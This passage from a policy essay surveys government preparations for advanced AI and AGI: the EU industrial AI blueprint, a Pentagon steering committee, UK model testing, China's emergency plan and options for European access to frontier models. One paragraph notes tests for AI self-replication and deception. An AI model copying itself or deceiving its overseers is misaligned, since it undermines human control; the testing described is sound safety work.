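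Von der Leyen had already lost a similar fight in 2024, when she had to withdraw the appointment of Markus Pieper, a member of her own party, as envoy for small businesses. In 2015 the EU Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with conflict-of-interest concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised her predecessor. In Snabe's case the Commission held firm, and he was still chairman of Siemens in December 2026, according to Bracy in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*.

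### What the blueprint contains and what it omits

Snabe handed over the blueprint early, on 30 November 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), this turned the planned report into a "blueprint with initial recommendations".

The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) lists the ten initiatives at the blueprint's centre. Six cover the sectors where Snabe thinks AI could help Europe most: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four cover AI models, governance, compute and semiconductors. Each initiative has a goal for 2030, such as the 15 per cent share of world compute, and steps to take within twelve months.

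For the robotics initiative, for example, Snabe argues that European factories will depend on foreign models and platforms unless Europe develops its own AI for robots. Europe already has industrial customers, hardware suppliers, model developers and researchers, but it lacks a mechanism to connect them and turn a first trial into wide adoption. Robots could also help outside factories. European healthcare is short of about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, and robots could take over some of the work in hospital logistics and patient care. Autonomous lorries could make up for a shortage of drivers.

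Snabe recommends simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding to speed up all ten initiatives. The EU is already offering some of the money. In July 2026 it opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories, two more than it had planned in late 2025, with up to €10 billion of public funds, which it hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

The blueprint isn't binding. The Commission is collecting comments until 22 January 2027, and von der Leyen has said that it will review progress in March, according to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026). Outsiders can ask then what has happened to each of the twelve-month steps, but the Commission set the date itself and could issue only a press release.

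The Commission's summary of the blueprint does not mention AGI. It also contains no emergency plan, no triggers for faster decision-making, and nothing on what Europe would do if the US government cut off its supply of chips or models. Sovereignty is a recurring theme, but the proposed remedy is to build more in Europe, which could take years, while a foreign government could restrict exports in a day.

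Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, reported from Brussels that the blueprint includes proposals for reforming tax and welfare, so neither belongs on the list of omissions. But none of the ten initiatives is devoted to them, which means they may have no 2030 goal or twelve-month steps of their own.

Most of these gaps follow from the mandate. The Commission asked how European industry could benefit from AI, and a report on that subject can reasonably leave out what happens if AI replaces most office workers. The blueprint covers how ordinary firms would adopt the technology better than the AGI proposal, which has no heading on it. A future commission on AGI could reuse that part of Snabe's work.

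Snabe consulted industry, policymakers and social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) and delivered the blueprint 180 days after being appointed, almost exactly the six months that Negele and colleagues allow. That deadline therefore looks feasible for initial recommendations by someone who already knows the field, but it may be too short for an AGI report, which would need the cooperation of finance ministries, armed forces and intelligence services.

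### Other advice to the European Commission

The AI Office had already asked experts about the most capable models, which are only part of Snabe's subject. Its Expert Forum on Frontier AI first met in April 2026 and brought together European AI developers, investors, researchers, think tanks and officials from the member states and the European Commission. The Commission published the results on 15 July in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026).

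The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive, and that compute and the energy to run it were the most urgent priorities for that period. They also wanted the EU to make it easier for growing companies to raise capital, for developers to know which training data they may legally use, and for employers to attract and keep talented staff. They thought private investment drives frontier AI, so removing these obstacles should come first. Some would add public support for a few risky projects where Europe might lead, including alternatives to the current approach to AI.

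On access to foreign models, the experts called for a clear assessment of Europe's leverage, including its market size, regulatory power and industrial base, and for a strategy to use it. They thought Europe could gain more leverage through trusted partners with similar problems. They also warned that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for frontier models, which weakens the case for relying on open-weight models alone, even if these are only a few months behind.

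This is the closest any EU body has come to addressing the questions on sovereignty and supply that Negele and colleagues want answered. But the document reports what participants said at a meeting and in written statements, and does not represent the Commission's official position. The AI Office has not yet ranked the recommendations. It says it will "work with others" to implement them, but does not assign each one to a particular institution. Some participants would benefit from the measures they discussed, such as easier access to capital for AI companies. The forum's three themes did not include effects on jobs, taxes or welfare.

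In November 2026, two of the Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement with quite different priorities. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act fully without compromising its existing laws. Low-risk uses of AI could go ahead quickly, but systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight.

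The two groups also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it, and to learn from failures and near misses as well as accidents. But these are principles. A minister would still need to know which agency should build the testing facilities and how much they would cost.

Two weeks after this defence of existing law, Snabe recommended simplifying the rules. The Commission can follow both pieces of advice if simplification means less duplicate paperwork, but it has to choose between them if simplification means fewer tests for the most autonomous systems.

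In her State of the Union address in September 2026, von der Leyen also argued for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). On receiving the blueprint, she said that European innovation had to reach hospitals, factories and farms within months. The two goals are compatible, because a hospital can adopt today's AI faster while developers build the next generation more slowly. But Europe has little direct control over the pace of development, since American and Chinese companies make nearly all the frontier models. Von der Leyen did not say in the speech what Europe could offer or threaten to make them slow down.

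There is still a case for a further report to the Commission, although a sceptic could reasonably say that it needs none. Between July and November 2026 the Commission received advice from more than 100 frontier AI experts, two standing advisory groups and a special envoy, and it could also draw on independent work such as *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. But each of these addressed a different question, and none of the contributors had the job of deciding what to do where the experts' wish to build faster, the ethics group's wish to test more and the President's wish to pace development conflict.

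### The report Congress ordered from the Pentagon

Every year the US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. Because the act almost always passes, members use it to carry many smaller projects. One such project in the act for 2026, signed into law on 18 December 2025, is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, with these duties:

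- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today, including AGI;
- forecast, over several time horizons, the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models and AI agents to neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computing;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's own systems would affect future military commanders;
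- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with measurable goals, resource needs and ways for humans to override it;
- propose defences against adversaries' AI.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense leads the committee with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US armed forces. Section 1535 names eleven other officials, including the deputy heads of the armed services and the under secretaries in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and the budget. The members can order their own staff to carry out the committee's recommendations, which neither Draghi nor Snabe could do.

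The drawback is the committee's narrow view, since nobody on it represents the Treasury, the Department of Labor or any other civilian department. The Secretary may invite "innovation centers", which could bring in outsiders, but the report would still be about defence. Its writers would also be assessing their own department, so they would lack the independence that Negele and colleagues want in a lead author.

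The Deputy Secretary must send the findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish everything except a classified annex. The Pentagon committee expires on 31 December 2027. A public report with a classified annex would suit Europe too, because it could discuss jobs and taxes openly while keeping an assessment of Europe's bargaining position secret.

The deadline, the public release and the expiry date all come from an earlier bill, *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July. Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Congress dropped AGI from the committee's name and left out the definition, though the final text still uses the term. It also required the committee to meet at least once every three months,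 removed a request to consider new ways of funding AGI, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees, and put more emphasis on oversight and human control.

Leaving AGI undefined lets the committee avoid an argument about wording, but it also makes a weak report easier to write. The first duty clearly concerns systems that don't exist yet, but others refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI, which could mean the chatbots officials use today. The committee could write mostly about those chatbots and still meet the legal requirements. Readers of the published version should therefore check how much of it deals with AI beyond current models.

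*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or held a first meeting. Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so this doesn't prove a delay. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff-level briefing on the plans within 60 days. By early December, the report was due in eight weeks.

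Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could become a formality. It has no budget or staff of its own and might meet only three or four times before the deadline. Its busy members could send subordinates, who would have less power and might produce a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the difficult disagreements. Still, similar committees have prompted the Pentagon to act on software modernisation and autonomous systems. The eleven months between the report and the expiry date also leave time to act on the findings, provided members of Congress keep asking about them.

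Hegseth's views may matter as much as the committee's resources. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, he told the department that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. The committee has to write about risk and human control, but Hegseth's deputy is one of its leaders. If its analysis favoured slower adoption, the deputy would have to contradict the Secretary's stated policy in a public report.

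President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force and named four officials to lead it (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, October 2026). A White House body can look across departments in a way that a Pentagon committee can't. But the force has no statutory authority, so its work depends on the President's continued interest. To get a report covering the whole government, Congress could use section 1535 as a template and add the civilian departments.

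### Britain's reliance on the AI Security Institute

In the British House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked what the government had done to assess when superintelligent AI would arrive and how it would affect the country (Hansard, 2026). Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He did not give a government estimate of when superintelligent AI would arrive.

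Lord Tarassenko then asked for a commission or working group of experts to investigate the impact of increasingly rapid progress towards superintelligent AI. The AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) would convene it together. Lord Leong neither accepted nor rejected the idea. He replied that the AI Security Institute had carried out more than 30 tests of frontier models in the previous couple of months, checking for dangers such as self-replication and deception.

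Those tests can show that a model is able to copy itself to another computer, which is vital for security, but not how the Treasury should replace lost income tax. When Lord Markham asked whether the government was getting its best minds to produce a forecast so that it could respond, Lord Leong listed £2 billion of spending on AI projects and £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. He also did not say when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, when asked five days after Baroness Lloyd of Effra had praised it in a debate on 29 January as a "clear international baseline".

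The government's approach has advantages. A permanent institute can test each new model as it appears, whereas a one-off report starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. The government is also setting up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to coordinate policy on jobs across departments. Together, the institute and the unit would cover two important parts of preparedness. But no one has the task of comparing the parts, for example by judging whether the next £100 million would do more good in model testing or in retraining.

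Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan comes closer to that, since it sets out 50 commitments on subjects such as computing infrastructure, skills and the use of AI in public services. Lord Leong said that the government had achieved 38 of them within a year. That is 76 per cent, far higher than the rate for Draghi's recommendations, though ministers were assessing their own progress and a promise to launch a programme is easier to keep than one to reform a market. The plan aims to make the most of AI rather than prepare for AGI. Britain has other models it could draw on, including the official scenarios it has published for the future of AI and the Warnock committee, which advised it on embryo research in the 1980s.

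### China's emergency plan and the UN report

In February 2025, China's Communist Party leadership and the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security among the risks to prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives officials a reason to watch for AI incidents and to decide in advance who would respond. Negele and colleagues would like Europe to take this step too.

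An emergency plan helps much less with gradual changes. If AI replaced office workers over five years, officials might never declare an emergency, even as tax revenue fell. The Chinese plan also doesn't compare policies or explain what the country should do if another state reached AGI first. The Chinese government, like others, may have studied these matters in secret, but a secret study can't help parliaments or the public judge whether the preparations are adequate.

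The UN document is entirely about AGI, but it has the least official backing of the five. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which commissioned it, consists of former Assembly presidents. They can offer advice, but they can't speak for member states or put an item on the Assembly's agenda. The panel that wrote the report included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, which gave it considerable technical credibility.

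The panel recommended that the General Assembly hold a special session on AGI. It suggested that the session consider a global observatory to track progress, a certification system for safe AGI, a framework convention and a possible UN agency. These proposals would be useful for the international part of a preparedness report, but they don't cover how a government should protect its power grid or fund its pensions, and no state has to respond to them. For these proposals to go further, a member state would have to persuade the others to hold the session.

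## Why study the problem first instead of acting at once?

Without a preparedness report, a government could still hire people to test frontier models, pay for datacentres or change its tax system. Negele and colleagues accept that starting with an elaborate report may look slow and bureaucratic, but they still think it is the right order, for three reasons.

### Costly mistakes and few chances to correct them

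A mistake in any policy large enough to matter would have serious consequences, and the EU may get only a few attempts. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a government that starts a huge programme in 2027 and discovers in 2030 that it chose badly may have no time for another.

This argument is stronger when a decision is harder to undo. A ministry can end a hiring scheme after a year and lose little, but a power line to a datacentre stays where it is even if companies no longer want to train models there. Some diplomatic moves are just as hard to reverse. If the EU threatened to withhold ASML's chip-making machines and Washington retaliated, withdrawing the threat might not restore the old relationship.

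The shortage of time is also a reason against a study, because a study takes time. The argument therefore supports a short study before large commitments that are hard to reverse, but it doesn't justify delaying a cheap trial.

### Shared assumptions across ministries

Ministries can undermine each other if they expect different things from AI. Suppose a labour ministry expects slow progress and retrains redundant factory workers for office jobs, while the economy ministry expects fast progress and subsidises companies to automate those jobs. Each policy makes sense on its own assumption, but the state would be paying both to train people for office jobs and to automate them, and the workers may lose their jobs a second time.

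EU plans have already had coordination problems. In late 2025 the Commission planned to launch a "Frontier AI Initiative" in early 2026, which would bring companies and academics together to develop frontier models. The gigafactories that could supply enough compute were not due until 2027 or 2028, so the first teams would have had to use much smaller facilities. A separate project with the same name was also announced at a Franco-German summit in November 2025.

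A good planning office could fix mismatched dates without any view on AGI. The retraining problem is harder because nobody can solve it without judging how fast AI will spread. Writing a joint report would also force governments to choose between goals. As Negele and colleagues point out, Europe can't maximise innovation, minimise every risk, keep complete privacy and full sovereignty, and avoid large investments all at once. Separate departments can each promise one of these because nobody has to check whether all the promises can be kept together.

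If all ministries plan around the same assumption, they can all be wrong. For example, if they all plan for AGI in 2035 and it arrives in 2029, none will be ready, whereas one might have been if they had planned for different dates. A report would therefore do better to give ministries the same few scenarios to plan for than a single date.

### How technical details change the policy

AI companies use compute both to train a model and to run it. Running a model is called inference, and a model often gives better answers when it runs for longer and works through intermediate steps. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what would happen to AI policy if more inference replaced larger training runs as the main source of progress.

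Rules based on training compute would become less effective first. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute counts for about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. If a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, those four tenfold increases would count for about 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute. The model would then perform roughly like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but a regulator who looked only at training compute would miss it.

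This has limits, because many methods stop helping after a certain amount of inference. But Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act with a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any obligation tied to inference.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that extending the rules to all large uses of compute would be more intrusive, because regulators would have to learn what each customer was using the compute for. An enormous training job is fairly easy to notice, but it is much harder to tell whether a busy datacentre is being used to answer ordinary questions or to make one model far more capable.

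A shift to inference would affect other policies too:

- **Datacentres.** Companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, so Europe could build smaller datacentres where the grid has room.
- **Open-weight models.** Users would have to pay for a lot of inference themselves, so these models would be less useful to Europe as a fallback, and also less dangerous in the wrong hands.
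- **Jobs.** The first human-level systems might cost more to run than a person's wages. If each task took 100 times as much inference, a company's chips could handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. Governments might then have some time to study such systems before employers adopted them widely.

All of this assumes that companies use the extra inference to serve customers. They could also use it to train the next model, and the consequences would be very different. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The program played better when it searched through possible moves. Its developers trained it to play that well without the search, then repeated the cycle. After 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

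When Ord wrote, nobody knew whether the same cycle would work for language models. If it does, progress could speed up inside a company without outsiders seeing it. A rule requiring companies to disclose their best internal models would then help a government more than another datacentre would.

So it matters a great deal to involve people who can tell these possibilities apart, though this is a better argument for expertise than for a one-off report. When Ord wrote, people inside the leading companies were reporting only modest gains from larger training runs. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including longer inference, but that larger training runs were still helping too. A commission that had treated the earlier accounts as settled could have advised against large training sites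 too early. Ord concludes that the shift makes agility, the ability to notice a change and adjust, especially important. Permanent staff are better placed to do that than a team that disbands after six months.

### A worked example

Economists define the value of information as how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns more first. The example below uses invented figures to show how to calculate it.

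Suppose Europe can invest €100 billion in AI infrastructure. If it turns out to need the infrastructure, it gets back €200 billion. If not, it gets back nothing. At even odds, the average return is €100 billion, so investing at once gains nothing on average.

Now suppose the government orders a study first and invests only if the researchers conclude that Europe needs the infrastructure. They are right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. At even odds, there are four possible outcomes:

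- In 40 per cent of cases Europe needs the infrastructure and the researchers see this. The government invests and gets €200 billion.
- In 10 per cent of cases Europe needs it but the researchers miss this. The government doesn't invest.
- In 40 per cent of cases Europe doesn't need it and the researchers see this. The government keeps its money.
- In 10 per cent of cases Europe doesn't need it but the researchers think it does. The government invests and gets nothing.

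The average return is 40 per cent of €200 billion, or €80 billion. The government invests in half of all cases, so the average cost is €50 billion. The study therefore raises the average value of the decision from zero to €30 billion, mostly by preventing bad investments.

But infrastructure that arrives late may earn less. If the delay destroys some share of the return, the government loses that share of the €80 billion. The value of studying first is then €30 billion minus that loss, so the study pays only if the delay destroys less than 37.5 per cent (30/80) of the return.

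The study adds nothing to the expected gain if experts already agree that there is an 80 per cent chance Europe will need the infrastructure. Investing at once then returns €160 billion on average, a net gain of €60 billion. With the study, the government invests in 68 per cent of cases: 64 per cent where the researchers correctly see a need and 4 per cent where they wrongly see one. On average it spends €68 billion and gets back €128 billion, so the net gain is also €60 billion.

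The study adds nothing because even a negative finding wouldn't make investing the worse choice. If the researchers concluded that Europe didn't need the infrastructure, the probability that it does would fall from 80 per cent to 50, where investing and not investing are worth the same. The government could have invested without the study, and any delay makes it worse off.

| Odds that Europe needs the infrastructure | Invest at once | Study first, delay costs nothing | Study first, delay destroys 20% of the return |
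|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −€60bn | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | €30bn | €14bn |
| 80% | €60bn | €60bn | €34bn |

At 20 per cent odds the study is also useless, because the government can decide not to invest, which is worth 0. A report helps most when opinion is divided and delay does little harm.

The study's value also depends on how accurate the researchers are. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, the study would be worth €10 billion at even odds with no delay, and it would no longer be worthwhile once delay destroyed a sixth of the return. Given how badly forecasters have judged AI progress, 80 per cent may be too optimistic for predicting when AGI will arrive, but it seems more realistic for questions such as how much tax revenue depends on wages.

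Opinion on AGI is clearly divided, but it is harder to judge how much a delay would reduce the return on preparation. One crude approach is to assume that the return shrinks in proportion to the preparation time lost. A government starting in December 2026 would then lose about 16 per cent of the return by waiting six months if AGI came at the start of 2030, and about 46 per cent if it came at the start of 2028. On these assumptions, a study is worth waiting for in the first case but not in the second. But datacentres that take four years to approve would miss both dates even if the government ordered them today, so faster permits would help more than skipping the study.

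### Could AI outrun the study?

A report on AI can be out of date before anyone reads it. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field was moving too quickly for just one report a year, since significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks.

Forecasts also change quickly. In November 2025 Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together forecasters who expected radical change within a decade and researchers who didn't. It gave the AI 2027 forecasters' median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The three medians had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April 2025 to 2030, 2035 and 2033 in November. The most pessimistic dates in a study carried out between those months would have slipped by two to four years. A year later, the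 same group shortened its timelines sharply.

Forecasts can become outdated, which is a serious problem for any report built around a date. But acting at once doesn't avoid this, because a policy adopted today also relies on today's forecasts, and a half-built datacentre is harder to revise than a chapter of a report. Large parts of a preparedness report would also age slowly, because the latest model makes little difference to who may take emergency decisions in the EU, or to how the Italian state would pay pensions if income tax revenue fell.

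The International AI Safety Report began publishing shorter updates between full editions, which helps with the parts that go out of date. The Commission could do the same by keeping a few staff on after it finishes its own report.

Studying the problem first is too slow for urgent dangers. If a new model could help people break into hospital networks, the government would have to respond within days, without waiting for a commission's report.

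### Could a report replace action?

Ordering a report lets a politician look active without making a decision. Ministers can spend six months answering awkward questions by saying the experts are still working, and then another year studying the recommendations. Critics point to Draghi's report, most of which the EU had not fully carried out after a year.

Negele and colleagues reply that Draghi's report still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. They expect a report on AGI to give leaders political cover for exceptional measures and to make fragmented responses harder to defend. That may be true, but changing the debate is only useful if it eventually leads to decisions.

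A low implementation rate doesn't prove that a report displaced action. The EU might have done even less without the Draghi report. Whether a report displaces action depends on what officials would have done in the same months without it, and for AGI this varies. For example, a study delays nothing if a finance ministry had no plans to prepare for lower income tax revenue, but it does harm if the AI Office was about to hire twenty model testers and froze the posts until the report came out.

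The opposite risk is that the money is committed before the report arrives. The Commission, for example, has already opened its call for AI gigafactories without any study of what Europe would need if AGI came. A report delivered after the contracts are signed could do little except criticise them.

The Commission could reduce both risks when it orders the report by listing the programmes that will continue regardless and the commitments that must wait. It could also set a date by which it has to accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and reserve the right to go ahead without the report if it is late.

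### Is AGI the right thing to study?

A study of the wrong problem could be worse than no study, because it would give bad policy an official justification. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities.

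Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients would benefit much sooner only if someone also found faster ways to test drugs safely. They want researchers to look for such bottlenecks and work out which can be removed. They also want serious reform of institutions and a range of defences against AI risks, including making AI systems do what people intend. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they want it to become central.

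Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised the term AGI itself in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. The scientists who built the first nuclear weapon knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and it affected the world immediately. By contrast, people would disagree about whether a system counted as AGI, and firms would need decades to adopt it, as they did with electricity and computers. So if a company announced that it had built AGI, a minister would have no particular reason to act that day. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather policymakers helped AI spread through the economy productively and safely.

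In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) criticise the European Commission for building technology executives' speculation about AGI into its plans, at taxpayers' expense and to the detriment of the environment. The EU wants to triple its datacentre capacity within five to seven years, although datacentres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

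According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, more than 70 AI scientists wrote to von der Leyen in 2025, asking her to retract her claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 and to seek impartial scientific evidence. An independent study could supply that evidence if its writers had no stake in the answer.

However, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to make arguments about bottlenecks irrelevant. If this prediction is right, a report about helping small firms adopt today's chatbots would be badly misdirected.

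The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, and the team plans to repeat the tests with better models. In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

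The framing objection is therefore mainly about what a report should cover, and it is a good one. A commission told to prepare for "AGI" could easily spend its first two months defining the term and predicting when AGI will arrive. It would do better if its mandate named specific capabilities and effects, such as AI that can carry out research by itself or a sharp fall in office employment, and required it to identify which institutions would slow down the benefits or fail to contain the harm. Most of that work would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change.

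### Acting while the study runs

Governments can study the problem and act at the same time, because some measures are worth taking whatever happens. These no-regret actions were a main subject of a roundtable at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, held it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, which also gave financial support. About 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society took part.

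The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about when AGI would come but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. Once AI systems act with more autonomy, they thought, dangers could appear quickly, and officials would need some practice by then. The Federation drew up six options for the US government:

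- define advanced AI by what it can do, and list signs that it is getting close;
- build the government's own capacity to test models, and set safety standards for high-risk uses;
- write contingency plans and rehearse them in war games;
- set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and emerging risks;
- create a coordination hub for the whole government, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center;
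- coordinate more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

Most of these could begin during a six-month study. War games are probably the clearest case, because they are cheap, don't depend on a forecast, and might help the study identify the weakest institutions. The hub is more doubtful, because creating it means reorganising the government, and a new agency will defend its powers even if the report later recommends a different structure. It would make sense to wait for the report before deciding whether to create the hub.

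The roundtable provides limited evidence that these are no-regret measures. Its rules kept speakers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many people supported each idea. The Federation presents the options for discussion and doesn't claim that any participant endorsed them.

The joint essay in Asterisk by Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 forecasters is more persuasive because they disagree about so much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, while the forecasters think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten. Yet they all want governments to build the technical expertise to track AI, and independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly. They also all support stronger protection for whistleblowers and oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. Measures that both groups favour are unlikely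 to look foolish later, although they didn't estimate the cost of these measures.

Some preparations are worth making early even though a government might regret them. In the invented example, a study at even odds was worth €14 billion when delay destroyed a fifth of the return. If the government used the months of study to secure sites, permits and grid connections, and this halved the loss, the study would be worth €22 billion. The government could therefore spend up to €8 billion on this early work and still benefit on average. The permits would be wasted if Europe then decided not to build, but they would have kept the option open for a fraction of the full price.

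In Europe, the EU AI Office could hire testers and agree reporting channels with companies, but member states would have to run most of the war games, which fall outside the Office's mandate. Staff would be the main constraint. Few people in European governments can evaluate a frontier model, and the report's lead author would want to borrow those same people, so each one who joined the drafting team would leave fewer to do the testing.

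## Which policy options would a report have to weigh?

A preparedness report would have to choose between options in at least four fields: access to frontier AI, emergency response, work and public revenue, and international order. Negele and colleagues leave these choices open. Other groups have made some of them, and in a few cases have included costs and targets. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is the fullest attempt for Europe, and it calls for governments to start acting in 2026 without waiting for an official report.

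### Access to frontier AI

Guaranteed access means having both the secured right and the practical ability to use frontier AI, including during a political dispute. Europe could build the models itself, build them with other middle powers, or secure access to foreign models through agreements. The strategy covers both domestic and foreign models but concentrates on foreign ones, because its authors expect a successful European project to be extremely expensive.

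According to *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's Council of Economic Experts, started the project with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a small Berlin think tank. The contributors wrote it between May and September 2026, and no company, government or EU institution funded it, commissioned it or directed its content. Its 14-member senior council includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, Yoshua Bengio and Margrethe Vestager, who used to run EU competition policy.

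Contributors to the strategy don't necessarily endorse all of it. Daron Acemoglu is also on the council, although he expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to GDP over ten years. Michiel Bakker of MIT worked on both the strategy and Negele and colleagues' paper, so the two are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

The strategy's three pillars are securing access to frontier AI, building economic strength, and safety. It puts access first because of four claims, which it calls contestable: transformative AI could arrive within a few years; access to the best models would then be essential for prosperity and sovereignty; Europe has no reliable access; and Europe will therefore depend on what foreign governments and companies decide.

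Events in 2026 support the third claim. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, only to selected American partners, so that they could prepare their defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months just to get a promise of access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-Americans from its two most capable models, and the company responded by temporarily switching them off for everyone. European companies and agencies lost access to the models even though the US government wasn't targeting Europe.

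**Building at home** would protect Europe from that kind of order. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". The strategy puts the cost of a serious attempt to catch up at about €800 billion over the first three years, four times what the EU's InvestAI programme is meant to mobilise. According to Nič, the strategy treats a half-hearted attempt as probably the worst option, presumably because Europe would pay a great deal and still need foreign models.

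The EU's current effort looks rather half-hearted. The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge will select one proposal to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. This could keep skilled people in Europe, but a single competition won't close the gap. There is some private demand for European suppliers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that ASML and four other large European organisations have bought several years of computing capacity that doesn't exist yet. But according to the strategy, the market pays a hundred times more for access to American frontier models than for a European "fast follower", so a company slightly behind the frontier might struggle to earn back its costs. It would still need American chips.

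**Building with other middle powers** would spread the cost. The Tony Blair Institute wants the EU to act together with Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and others, and to treat digital sovereignty as leverage instead of self-sufficiency. A coalition that included South Korea, which makes much of the memory used in AI chips, would also be harder for Washington to pressure. The main drawback is delay, since the partners would have to agree on who pays, where the datacentres go and who gets the model first in a crisis. Reaching agreement could easily take a year, and frontier models would keep advancing in the meantime.

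**Securing access to foreign models**, which the strategy calls "compute for access", is the option it develops furthest. American and Chinese companies urgently need places to build datacentres and connect them quickly. A European country would offer a site, a fast permit and a grid connection. In return, the company would sign a contract giving Europeans the same access to its models as customers in its home country, including to restricted releases like the one in April. If the company broke the contract, it would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, the use of its chips.

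RAND Europe (2025) had already given the European Commission similar advice. It recommended against seeking sovereignty in every layer of AI technology and favoured "strategic indispensability", which means owning infrastructure that others need and using it to negotiate. ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, also wants Europe to build faster, but within the existing Western system of chips and controls and without excluding suppliers because of their nationality.

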